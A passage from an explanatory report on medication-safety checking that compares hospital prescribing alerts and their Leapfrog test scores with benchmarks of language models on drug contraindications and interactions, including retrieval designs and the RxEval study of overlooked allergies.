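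A check for illnesses can also fail because of its list of diagnosis codes. Allergy entries and drug orders both name drugs, so they can share a vocabulary, but someone has to decide which diagnosis codes count as "asthma" in the rule, and hospitals can change that list. If a patient's code is not on the list, no warning appears, even though the record includes the illness and the knowledge base contains the rule.

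Alerts can also miss contraindications that arise from past illnesses. Leapfrog's guidance gives the example of ketorolac, a painkiller that is contraindicated for anyone who has ever had a stomach ulcer. Prasugrel, which prevents blood clots, is contraindicated for anyone who has ever had a stroke. A doctor who deletes a healed ulcer to tidy the problem list also removes the entry that would have triggered the ketorolac warning.

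Drug-illness alerts depend more than other alerts on the problem list, which routine care does not fill in automatically. When a doctor orders a drug, the software adds it to the medicine list, and kidney function comes straight from the laboratory. Hospitals can make the allergy field compulsory at admission, as one study in the allergy review recommends. But a doctor can treat a patient's asthma for years and describe it in every note without adding its code to the problem list. As the previous section showed, about half of patients with some common illnesses have no problem-list entry for them.

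Pregnancy is especially difficult to track because it begins and ends within months, and someone has to update the problem list both times. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate there. Warnings about drugs that harm a fetus therefore often fail to appear, although the knowledge bases contain the rules.

### The Leapfrog test

Holmgren and Bates measured hospital software using simulated orders from a test that Leapfrog runs. Researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston designed the test, and Leapfrog has included it in its annual hospital survey since 2008.

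To test its prescribing alerts, a hospital downloads 10 to 14 fictitious patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its live system as if admitting them. A clinician then places dangerous orders for these patients and records every warning. Orders for drugs the hospital doesn't stock are left out of the score, but if its software lacks a type of alert, the orders that test for it count as missed. Hospitals have six hours to finish and usually need two or three. Fewer than 1% are disqualified each year for running out of time or for reporting too many warnings on harmless orders.

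*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when hospital software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Allergy alerts scored highest throughout, improving from 92.9% to 98.4%. Drug-illness alerts scored lowest, rising from 20.4% to 33.2%.

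*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) gives average scores in the other categories for 112 hospitals that took the test in 2017 or 2018. This smaller group scored close to the national average for allergies and illnesses, so its other scores are probably close to the national averages too.

| Type of dangerous order | Average share that produced a warning, 112 hospitals |
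|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 98.1% |
| Single dose too high | 88.2% |
| Daily dose too high | 87.7% |
| Interaction with another drug | 77.5% |
| Unsafe given laboratory results, including kidney function | 52.4% |
| Unsafe given the patient's illness | 32.4% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 31.4% |

The difficulty of obtaining the data does not fully explain the ranking. Age alerts did worst, even though every record contains the patient's age. Kidney results arrive from the laboratory without extra work by the doctor, but hospitals caught only about half of the orders in that category. In these cases the software had the data but did not use it, because the hospital either lacked the rule or had switched it off.

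Scores also varied widely between hospitals. In the 2018 national results, the drug-illness score had a standard deviation of 35.8 percentage points, which was larger than its average. On a scale from 0 to 100, this means that many hospitals scored close to zero while others did well. Several hospitals earned a perfect score in every category.

Part of the ten-year trend may reflect which hospitals took the test, since only 157 took it in 2009 and 1,812 took it in 2018. The hospitals also volunteered, and Classen's team suspects that volunteers care more about safety than other hospitals do. If so, hospitals nationwide would have scored lower on average.

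### The newest figures and the 2026 standard

The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (May 2026) reported that 90% of hospitals met the group's standard for ordering software in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. These figures are the share of hospitals that passed, not the share of dangerous orders that the software caught. The 66% is also separate from the average test score in 2018, which was 65.6%.

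Leapfrog's pass mark is fairly low. According to its *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders by computer, and its software must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. The scoring table in the *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026) is slightly more lenient, giving the top rating to hospitals that enter 75% of orders by computer if they also reach 60% on the test.

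The 2026 test has eight categories. If each had the same number of orders, a hospital could fail every order in three of them and still pass with 62.5%. The three could be illness, age and laboratory results, which had some of the lowest scores in 2017 and 2018. The May announcement gives no scores by category, so it does not show whether hospitals have improved in those three.

None of the eight categories covers allergies. The test's designers dropped allergy alerts because hospitals had done consistently well on them since 2018. The fictitious patients still have allergies in their profiles, but only for realism. Removing the easiest category makes the test harder, which makes the higher pass rate more impressive. However, the test would no longer detect a failure in a hospital's allergy alerts, for example after a software update.

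A newer category contains harmless drug combinations, such as the blood pressure drugs captopril and hydrochlorothiazide, and hospitals get credit for not interrupting the doctor about them. The score therefore now reflects sensitivity and, to a small extent, specificity.

Leapfrog may soon become stricter about what counts as a warning. Its *Summary of Changes to the 2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) reports an expert panel's finding that alerts which do not interrupt the doctor had become less effective, and Leapfrog plans new expectations for 2027. A warning that goes only to a pharmacist generally earns no credit, although some hospitals objected that pharmacists prevent errors too. Since 2026, hospitals must also answer questions about any AI they use in managing medicines. Leapfrog doesn't score the answers but will use them to study whether AI products affect test results.

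### The same knowledge base, in the box and in the hospital

Low scores could mean that the knowledge bases lack the right rules, or that hospitals do not use the rules they have bought. To distinguish these explanations, Co and colleagues took a version of the test that a randomly chosen hospital had taken in 2018 and ran it on Medi-Span outside any hospital's record system, with every possible alert switched on. They compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span. They excluded the laboratory and drug-monitoring categories, which they could not test this way, from both sets of scores.

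| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span, fully enabled | Average of hospitals using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route (such as injection into the spine) | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | 100% | 22.0% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** |

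The knowledge base contained the rules for the illness and age orders, but most hospitals were not getting warnings from them. Even among potentially fatal orders, the hospitals caught 81.2%, while the fully enabled product caught all of them.

The hospitals' own settings seem to be the main cause of the gap. In every category at least one hospital scored 0%, which suggests that some had switched off whole groups of alerts or that the alerts were not working. Others had probably raised the severity needed for an interaction warning, allowed larger overdoses before a dose warning, or narrowed the list of diagnosis codes. Co and colleagues give these as examples of changes hospitals can and do make, but they did not inspect each hospital's settings, so their study cannot measure how much each change contributed.

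The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores across 358 hospitals tested between 2017 and 2019. It explained 9.9% in the earlier national study, which included hospitals with any knowledge base. In the 2024 test, one group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and knowledge base scored from 26% to 89%. Because of such differences, Leapfrog does not let a hospital group take the test once for all its sites.

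Wrong-route orders are the exception in the table, and they show that a hospital can prevent an error without an alert. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is deadly if injected into the spine. Some hospitals have removed the spinal route from the drug's ordering menu, so doctors cannot select it and no alert is needed. Medi-Span's editors had left out some unlikely wrong-route scenarios, and the company is now adding them.

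The 94% should not be read as a target. Employees of Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells Medi-Span, co-wrote the paper, and the comparison is flattering to the product because the paper does not report how many harmless orders it would flag with every alert switched on. Hospitals switch alerts off largely to avoid such false alarms. Each category of the test probably contains only a handful of orders, so a score of 100% in a category means that the product caught those few. The comparison does show that most of the missing warnings were available. Some hospitals scored 100% overall with their own settings, so a hospital can do much better than the average without failing the test for false alarms.

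Poor records may also contribute indirectly to the gap. A hospital that knows its problem lists are unreliable has less reason to maintain drug-illness alerts, because they would miss many patients and go off for illnesses that ended years ago. If so, switching the alerts back on would achieve little until the lists improve.

### Complete records on test day

The fictitious patients' allergies and diagnoses are all in the record, so the test measures a hospital's rules and settings. Real patients' records will lack some of the facts that should trigger a warning, so for the same orders and settings, the share of dangerous orders caught can only be lower.

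If a hospital's rules catch 33% of dangerous drug-illness orders when the illness is on the problem list, and the list includes half of the relevant illnesses, the alerts will catch about 17% of all such orders. The loss is smaller for allergy alerts. In the Madrid comparison, the hospital's own list had an allergy for 82% of the patients with one documented anywhere. With a test score of 98%, alerts using that list would catch about 80%. These figures come from different hospitals and countries, so they are only an illustration, but they suggest that allergy alerts with near-perfect test scores can still miss one allergy in five.

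Hospitals with higher scores seem to harm fewer patients. Classen's team cites a 2013 study in which each additional five percentage points on the test was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Co and colleagues describe the same result as a 43% reduction for every five points. The alerts alone are unlikely to have caused this, because if the reductions compounded, a hospital that raised its score by 30 points would eliminate about 97% of its preventable drug injuries. More likely, hospitals that take care over their alerts also take care over other things, such as keeping allergy and problem lists up to date.

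## Whether language models know which drugs are ruled out

A hospital can check its alert settings to see whether stomach ulcers are listed as a contraindication for ketorolac. A language model has no such list to check because its drug information comes from its training text, so the only practical way to find out whether it has learned a particular contraindication is to ask it.

The cleanest test hands the model the patient's illness or other medicines and asks only about the drug. A bad record then can't explain a wrong answer, so the test measures the fourth of the five steps, recognising the danger. (Two benchmarks, RxSafeBench and RxEval, put the fact inside a longer case, which also tests whether the model uses it.)

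### Benefits and dangers in ordinary text

Articles about a drug mostly describe what it is for. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) measured how much less these articles cover who should avoid it. They used PrimeKG, a public medical database that links each drug to the illnesses it treats and the illnesses that make it dangerous. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three illnesses of each kind at random. They searched for the names of those illnesses in the drug's English Wikipedia article and in up to 40 abstracts from the research index PubMed. For the 472 drugs with an FDA label, they searched the label too.

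| Text searched | Names an illness the drug treats | Names an illness that makes it unsafe | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds ratio compares each drug's uses with the same drug's contraindications. Famous drugs have long articles that contain more facts of every kind, so comparing the uses of a famous drug with the contraindications of an obscure one would mostly measure how well known the drugs are.

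Suppose the article on drug A names two of its three uses and one of its three contraindications. The odds of being named are the named facts divided by the unnamed ones, which gives 2/1 for uses and 1/2 for contraindications. Drug A's odds ratio is therefore 4. The article on drug B names one of three in both groups, so its odds ratio is 1. To combine them, the researchers multiplied each drug's named uses by its unnamed contraindications, and its unnamed uses by its named contraindications. They divided both products by the drug's number of facts, added them up across drugs, and divided the first sum by the second:

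(2×2/6 + 1×2/6) / (1×1/6 + 2×1/6) = 1 / 0.5 = 2

A drug whose article mentions none of the six facts adds zero to both sums, so it doesn't affect the result. In percentage terms, Wikipedia and PubMed together mention uses about 1.8 times as often as contraindications, slightly less than the "twice as often" that an odds ratio of 2.19 might suggest.

An illness can appear in an article without any warning about the drug, so the researchers had a language model check whether the matching sentences stated the right relationship. It agreed with the majority of four human readers on 95.5% of a sample. The gap remained when only sentences that stated the right relationship were counted, with odds ratios of 2.70 for Wikipedia and 2.09 for PubMed. The PubMed search did not cause the gap either, since half of that search looked specifically for papers on harm.

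Part of the gap arises because PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as uses, and no short article could include them all. When the researchers held the number of listed facts fixed in a separate regression, the odds ratio for the combined text was about 1.4. They found no clear gap for drugs with 13 or more facts of a given kind.

PrimeKG also uses "contraindication" loosely. Of the matching safety sentences that the human readers checked, only 10% to 11% were prohibitions. More than 80% were warnings, such as that ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack. The study is therefore mainly about relative contraindications and side effects, which prescribers still need to know about.

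### What small models know

Rayeed and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, on 600 uses and 600 contraindications. Each question named a drug and offered five illnesses, one of them correct, so guessing would score 20%.

The smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the largest has 14 billion. Accuracy on drug uses rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest. Accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%, so even the largest model did little better than guessing.

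Language models may do worse on contraindications than on uses because less text mentions them. Wikipedia named only 40 of the 600 contraindications in the test, against 101 of the 600 uses. But missing text can't be the only cause, because the largest model got just 40.0% of those 40 contraindications right, compared with 84.2% of the 101 uses. The researchers suggest that the layout of articles also contributes, because an article opens with what a drug treats and mentions each danger once, in a long list.

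The link to training data is a correlation, and the study did not trace any answer to a training document. Developers rarely publish what their models trained on, but the training data for OLMo 2, another model the study tested, is public, so researchers could count how often each contraindication appears in it.

A second test used harder questions, in which the wrong answers were illnesses closely related to the correct one and models could also answer that there was not enough information. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, scored between 12.8% and 33.0% on contraindications. Some questions required finer distinctions than a prescribing decision does. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and PrimeKG records the contraindication as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". A model that chose "myasthenia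 gravis with thymus hyperplasia" was marked wrong, although a warning about either form would have protected the patient.

These scores shouldn't be applied to the models people use today, because the study tested only small models from 2024. Leading models are much larger and have probably trained on FDA labels, which are public. The study also asked models to pick the dangerous illness for a drug from a list. In a real check, the prescriber already knows that the patient has myasthenia gravis and wants to know if ciprofloxacin is safe, which may be an easier question.

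### Larger and newer models

Older commercial models improved from one generation to the next. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* describes a study that classified the safety of drugs for patients with kidney disease. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with Micromedex, a commercial drug database, 64.5% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 did so 81.4% of the time.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 47 questions about women's health. Each model answered every question three times, in its own words and without looking anything up. One of the 23 marking criteria was awareness of contraindications, and the models' pass rates on it ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%.

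Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, marked the answers using clinicians' answers and a checklist for each question. It was told to fail an answer on any criterion that the answer didn't clearly meet. When GPT-5.4 also marked the answers, the two judges gave the same overall verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) only 51.6% of the time, but they ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.916). Sonnet 4.6 also took the test and came second to Opus 4.6, a model from the same company. It did not see the models' names when marking, but it may still have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own.

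A model could also score poorly on this criterion by leaving out a contraindication that it would have identified if asked. Only six of the 47 questions targeted contraindications or doses, so models often had to raise contraindications unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 21st of the 22 models, and 90.8% of its answers contained an unsafe recommendation or an unsafe omission. But it caught every serious interaction when asked directly about interactions in a dental study. The two tests covered different drugs, but the contrast suggests that lack of knowledge does not fully explain its poor result here. Factual errors were also a minority of one model's failures in a test on NHS patients' records.

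A high overall score did not guarantee safe answers. GPT-5.4 scored 66.8% overall, not far behind Opus 4.6 at 72.1%, but 47.5% of its answers contained an unsafe recommendation or omission, compared with 12.8% for Opus. Newer models may do better.

### Screening for interactions

Models are easier to test on drug interactions than on illnesses because curated databases already list the answers. The dental study, *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025), tested five models on 500 invented patients having a wisdom tooth removed. Each patient took regular medicines and would also receive a painkiller, an antibiotic and a steroid.

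The models rated each case on the scale used by Lexicomp, another commercial database, where A means no interaction, B means no action needed, C means monitor the patient, D means consider changing the treatment, and X means avoid the combination. Three experienced oral surgeons set the correct answers and could consult Lexicomp and two other references. If the references disagreed, the surgeons used the more serious rating. In the table, D and X count as serious.

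| Model | Sensitivity for serious interactions | Specificity | Same letter as the surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | about 56% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% | 50.6% |

The percentages imply that 50 of the 500 cases had a serious interaction. GPT-5 flagged 49 of them, but it also flagged 195 (43%) of the other 450, so only one warning in five was correct. That share falls as serious interactions get rarer. If only five of the 500 patients had one, the same error rates would produce about 215 false warnings and five true ones.

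DeepSeek-Chat, by contrast, raised no false alarms but missed 41 of the 50 serious cases. It still had the highest accuracy of the five models, at 91.8%, and agreed with the surgeons most often on the exact letter. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a check that flagged nothing would have scored 90%.

All 500 patients received the same kinds of drugs after surgery, so the study covered a narrow range of combinations. It also had very few cases rated X, so it barely tested outright prohibitions.

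Real patients' medicine lists produced even more false warnings. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave ChatGPT-5 the medicines of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital. They asked it to report only interactions in categories D and X, then compared its answers with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference service that uses the same letters.

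ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate rated only 80 of those interactions D or X, and it listed no interaction at all for 349. ChatGPT-5 raised at least one alert for each of the 17 patients for whom UpToDate found nothing serious. It also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated D.

The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% come from the other 84 patients. They measure how well ChatGPT-5 told category D from category X, not how many interactions it caught. The patient counts are hard to reconcile, because UpToDate supposedly found a serious interaction in 84 of the 101 patients, but the median number of interactions it found per patient was zero.

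Long medicine lists are difficult partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of drugs. Four drugs make six pairs, and eight drugs, the median in the Turkish study, make 28. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three older or smaller models on 750 scenarios that pharmacists had checked. The models were right 81.5% to 86.6% of the time when choosing which of two drugs interacted with a third, and 68.6% to 80.0% of the time when finding the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Every list contained an interacting pair, so the test did not measure how often the models would warn about a safe list.

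The models did worst at judging severity. They were shown two drugs and a proposed severity category, which was wrong half the time. The best model recognised only 61.7% of the correct categories. The models' answers also varied when the researchers ran each question nine times, and on this task they scored only 31% to 43% for consistently reaching the right answer. A prescriber who asks once can't tell whether asking again would give a different answer.

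A specialised model did better on false warnings. Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, tested Katana AI, a language model built for healthcare, on the charts of 39 surgical patients. The model reported 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct according to the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference, compared with 85.9% of those reported by pharmacists. These percentages don't measure sensitivity, the share of actual interactions that were found, so a system could score just as well while missing most of them.

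### Databases disagree too

All of these studies treat a database or an expert panel as correct. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free website Drugs.com to check 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, all of which included an anticoagulant (a blood thinner). Together the three databases listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs, but only 107 appeared in all three, and 799 appeared in just one.

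If a researcher treated Lexicomp as correct and scored Drugs.com against it, as others have scored language models, the study's counts imply that Drugs.com would catch 170 of Lexicomp's 582 pairs, a sensitivity of 29%. Of the 598 warnings from Drugs.com, 428 would count as false. Many people rely on Drugs.com, but a language model with the same results would look useless.

The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it includes pairs of every severity and most of the warnings from these two databases were for moderate interactions. The databases probably agree more about the deadliest combinations. But all three gave the same severity to only 39 of the 107 pairs they all listed. Micromedex rates the anticoagulant apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac as a major interaction, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor.

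Other drugs show the same pattern. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* looked at SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, and found that Drugs.com reported the most interactions and Micromedex the fewest. Possible reasons include different criteria for defining an interaction and different update schedules. Agreement is even lower for herbal remedies. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, only two of 120 herb–drug pairs appeared in all four databases the researchers checked.

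Some of ChatGPT-5's 349 alerts in intensive care may therefore concern interactions that another database lists. Fewer of the alerts would then be wrong, but they would not necessarily be more useful, since an intensive-care doctor would still have to read seven per patient. A difference of a few points between two models may also depend on which database a researcher chose. A fairer test would use drug pairs on which several databases agree and count disputed pairs separately.

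### Looking the answer up

Retrieval gives a language model passages from outside sources before it answers, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. This works only if the passages contain the needed fact.

Rayeed and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving them first a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed and then one from the drug's FDA label. With the label passage, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the illness, but fell by 4.9 points on the 211 where it did not. Over all 346 questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

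The models could use written information about contraindications about as well as information about uses. When a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed named the illness, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses, compared with no passage. But the models declined to answer a third of the contraindication questions even when the label passage named the illness. This may be because the questions asked when a drug "must not be given", while most of the sentences only warned of a risk.

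The researchers took each passage from the text around mentions of the correct answer, which helps a model a great deal on a quiz. A real contraindication check can legitimately do much the same, because the system is given the patient's illness and can search the drug label for it.

That search has to cover the whole label, as the amoxicillin example showed. The contraindications section mentioned 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications, while the whole label mentioned 22.9%. Most of those found elsewhere in the label were in the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, or the section on specific patient groups. Human readers checked 50 facts the search had not found in the contraindications section and agreed that 45 were absent, so different wording explains few of the misses.

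A label can also mislead. When the researchers looked up tretinoin, a skin drug, the search returned the label of a gel that combines it with the antibiotic clindamycin. That label warns about inflammatory bowel disease because of the clindamycin, so a system that used the label would needlessly warn some patients against tretinoin.

Structured drug databases avoid some of these problems because each entry covers one restriction. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, connected GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to South Korea's official drug-safety database. The system answers questions such as whether a pregnant woman can take a certain brand of tablet, in four steps:

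1. It searches the database by meaning, using numerical representations of the question and the entries.
2. It searches again by keyword.
3. It merges the two sets of results and puts the most relevant entries first.
4. It adds the best entries to the question, and the language model answers.

The researchers tested it on 100 questions about pregnancy, 100 about children and 100 about pairs of drugs. Half of the questions in each group involved a real contraindication.

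Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini was right 50% to 52% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of warnings that are right, was 0.67 or 0.68. A check that flags every drug would get almost the same results, so the model probably flagged nearly everything as contraindicated. With retrieval, accuracy in the paper's results table was 94% for pregnancy, 92% for children and 79% for drug pairs. The abstract gives 87% for pregnancy, 94% for age and 89% for drug pairs, but the detailed counts for drug pairs match the table.

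The system missed five of the 50 contraindications in pregnancy and six of the 50 in children, but 21 of the 50 forbidden drug pairs. These errors are dangerous because the database contains only contraindications, so the system treats drugs as safe when its search fails to find an entry. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied this time to knowledge about drugs. If GPT-4o mini alone did flag nearly everything, retrieval removed its false alarms about drug pairs but also made it miss more of the forbidden ones.

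Drug pairs are probably hardest because the search has to find the one entry that names both drugs among many that name only one. An ordinary database query would not have this trouble. Blotske and colleagues point out that rule-based software finds every interaction in its database when queried. A safer design might use the language model only to identify the ingredients in the question, and leave the look-up to an exact query. The query could then return different answers for "both drugs found, no contraindication listed" and "drug not found". Rayeed and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for labels, in which the system first checks whether the text names the patient's illness and declines to answer if it doesn't, but they have not yet built or tested it.

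An AI tool can identify a drug interaction correctly and still differ from a human-curated reference on how serious it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI, a retrieval-based tool from the publisher Elsevier, with LexiDrug, the newer name for Lexicomp. On 280 well-known interacting pairs, the two agreed more than 99% of the time about whether one drug changes the other's level in the body or its effect. But ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding the combination for 174 pairs and adjusting the treatment for 32, while LexiDrug advised avoiding it for 110 and adjusting the treatment for 108.

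ClinicalKey AI also described the evidence as high-quality for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in LexiDrug. The researchers suspect that ClinicalKey AI treats a detailed article in a good journal as strong evidence, even if it describes only a few patients. All 280 pairs were known interactions, so the study could not measure false warnings about safe combinations.

Excessive caution can harm patients. The body needs stomach acid to absorb some cancer drugs, such as erlotinib and dasatinib, and common heartburn medicines can cut absorption by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often advised against taking the two kinds of drug together. A patient whose doctor followed that advice could be left with untreated heartburn or a less effective cancer drug.

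## When the fact is in the record but the model does not use it

In most of the tests in the previous section, the question itself stated the patient's illness or medicines. But a hospital record can run to thousands of words, and the line that rules out a drug may be far from the order. A model can have the old letter about the patient's penicillin allergy in its input, be able to identify amoxicillin as a penicillin, and still recommend amoxicillin.

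A model sometimes overlooks a fact that the record states, such as "allergic to heparin", or fails to infer one that the record only implies. For example, healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a creatinine result of 2.3 mg/dL, about twice the normal level, usually means that the kidneys are working poorly. If the record doesn't mention kidney disease, the model has to infer the kidney problem from the creatinine result before it can identify a drug as unsafe. Repeating the allergy list might stop a model from overlooking an allergy, but it can't help the model infer an illness that the record doesn't name.

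### RxEval

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from real hospital admissions. Its 584 patients come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from the same Boston hospital as the discharge summaries described earlier.

Each question is set at a moment in a hospital stay when a doctor placed new orders. The model receives a profile of the patient, with past illnesses, allergies and home medicines, and a dated timeline of laboratory results, scans, procedures and earlier orders. Half of the questions are longer than about 2,300 words. The model chooses from a list of drugs, each with a dose and a route. The average list has seven options, two of which are correct, meaning the patient's doctors ordered them at that moment.

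Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series helped to build the wrong options, in three steps:

1. A model writes out the reasoning behind a correct order. In the paper's example, a scan shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. A penicillin allergy rules out penicillins and their relatives, and failing kidneys call for an adjusted dose. This leads to the antibiotic levofloxacin.
2. A model drops or changes one step and picks the drug that would then make sense. Without the allergy step, amoxicillin-clavulanate (the drug that killed Margaret McNaughton) is a standard choice, so it becomes a wrong option.
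3. A model checks that the record contains the fact that rules the option out, and that the option can't be dismissed without it. Nitrofurantoin would fail this check because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone.

A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate for the patient and the rest debatable.

| Model | Questions exactly right | Chosen drugs that were correct | Correct drugs that the model chose |
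|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 80.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.7% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1% | 67.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

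The other seven models, all open, got between 1.4% and 16.7% of the questions exactly right. The paper's abstract gives 46.10% as the best score. That is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest F1, a measure combining the last two columns, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both got more questions exactly right.

The scores don't measure how often a model would prescribe something dangerous. Some wrong options are contraindicated, but others are unnecessary at that moment or right for a later stage of treatment. A model also fails a question by leaving out a drug, and GPT-5 left out nearly a third of the drugs the doctors had ordered. It was exactly right on 69.2% of the questions with one correct drug but only 6.0% of those with seven or more.

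RxEval shows that medical knowledge is not enough. All eight commercial models score above 89% on MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams, and three open models with extra medical training barely beat the general models they were based on. Most models also did worse with longer records. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell from 75.1 on questions from early in an admission to 68.3 on late ones, although GPT-5 did about equally well throughout.

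### Overlooked allergies

In one RxEval question, GPT-5.4 chose the blood thinner enoxaparin for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Enoxaparin is a form of heparin, so avoiding the error takes some drug knowledge, but GPT-5.4 almost certainly has it. In another question, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such errors came from missing knowledge. They took the questions in which a model had chosen a drug from the patient's allergy list and asked them again with the list repeated at the end of the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash then avoided every listed drug in 59 of 70 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 58 of 67. Across both models, repeating the list fixed 117 of 137 errors (85.4%).

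The models therefore had enough knowledge to avoid most of these drugs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had given too little weight to an allergy field near the start of a long prompt. That seems likely, but the repeated list may also have been a hint that the question was about allergies. Repeating some other part of the profile would have helped separate the two explanations. It would also be useful to know whether the repeated list made the models avoid safe drugs, since the experiment included only questions they had got wrong.

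The experiment covered only the two Gemini Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper than the leading ones. The paper gives no overall rate of allergy errors, but the 70 and 67 errors amount to about 4.5% and 4.3% of all questions. Many questions probably offered no drug from the patient's allergy list, so the error rate on questions where a mistake was possible could be much higher.

Repeating the allergy list adds almost nothing to the prompt, so there is little reason for a prescribing system not to do it. Other contraindications are harder to handle this way because somebody has to decide in advance which facts to repeat. Allergies have their own field, but a stomach ulcer from ten years ago may be one line in a long history, and repeating the whole history would just make the prompt longer.

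### Illnesses that nobody wrote down

Models also made errors of inference on RxEval. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium sulfate for the patient with a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, although the kidneys clear magnesium and it can build up to dangerous levels when they work poorly. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to identify alcohol withdrawal as the cause of high blood pressure and chose labetalol.

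A medicine list can imply an illness too. *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of how well models find medical conditions in notes, includes a note about a patient taking calcium acetate with meals, the antiviral valganciclovir three times a week and a high dose of the diuretic furosemide. An expert judged that this combination strongly implied kidney failure. GPT-5 answered that kidney failure was unrelated to the note because the note didn't mention it. A drug check that made the same mistake could approve a drug that is dangerous for someone with kidney failure.

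Such gaps are common in intensive care. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,582 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. In 29.9% of them, the patient was receiving a drug listed as contraindicated for a problem that appeared in the laboratory results, such as creatinine above 2.0 or a very low platelet count, but was missing from the coded diagnoses. The share of patients who received an unsafe prescription may be lower, because the contraindications came from PrimeKG, the database whose entries are mostly warnings, and intensive-care doctors watch laboratory results closely and may have accepted the risk. But a check that used only the diagnosis codes would have missed the problem in all of these stays.

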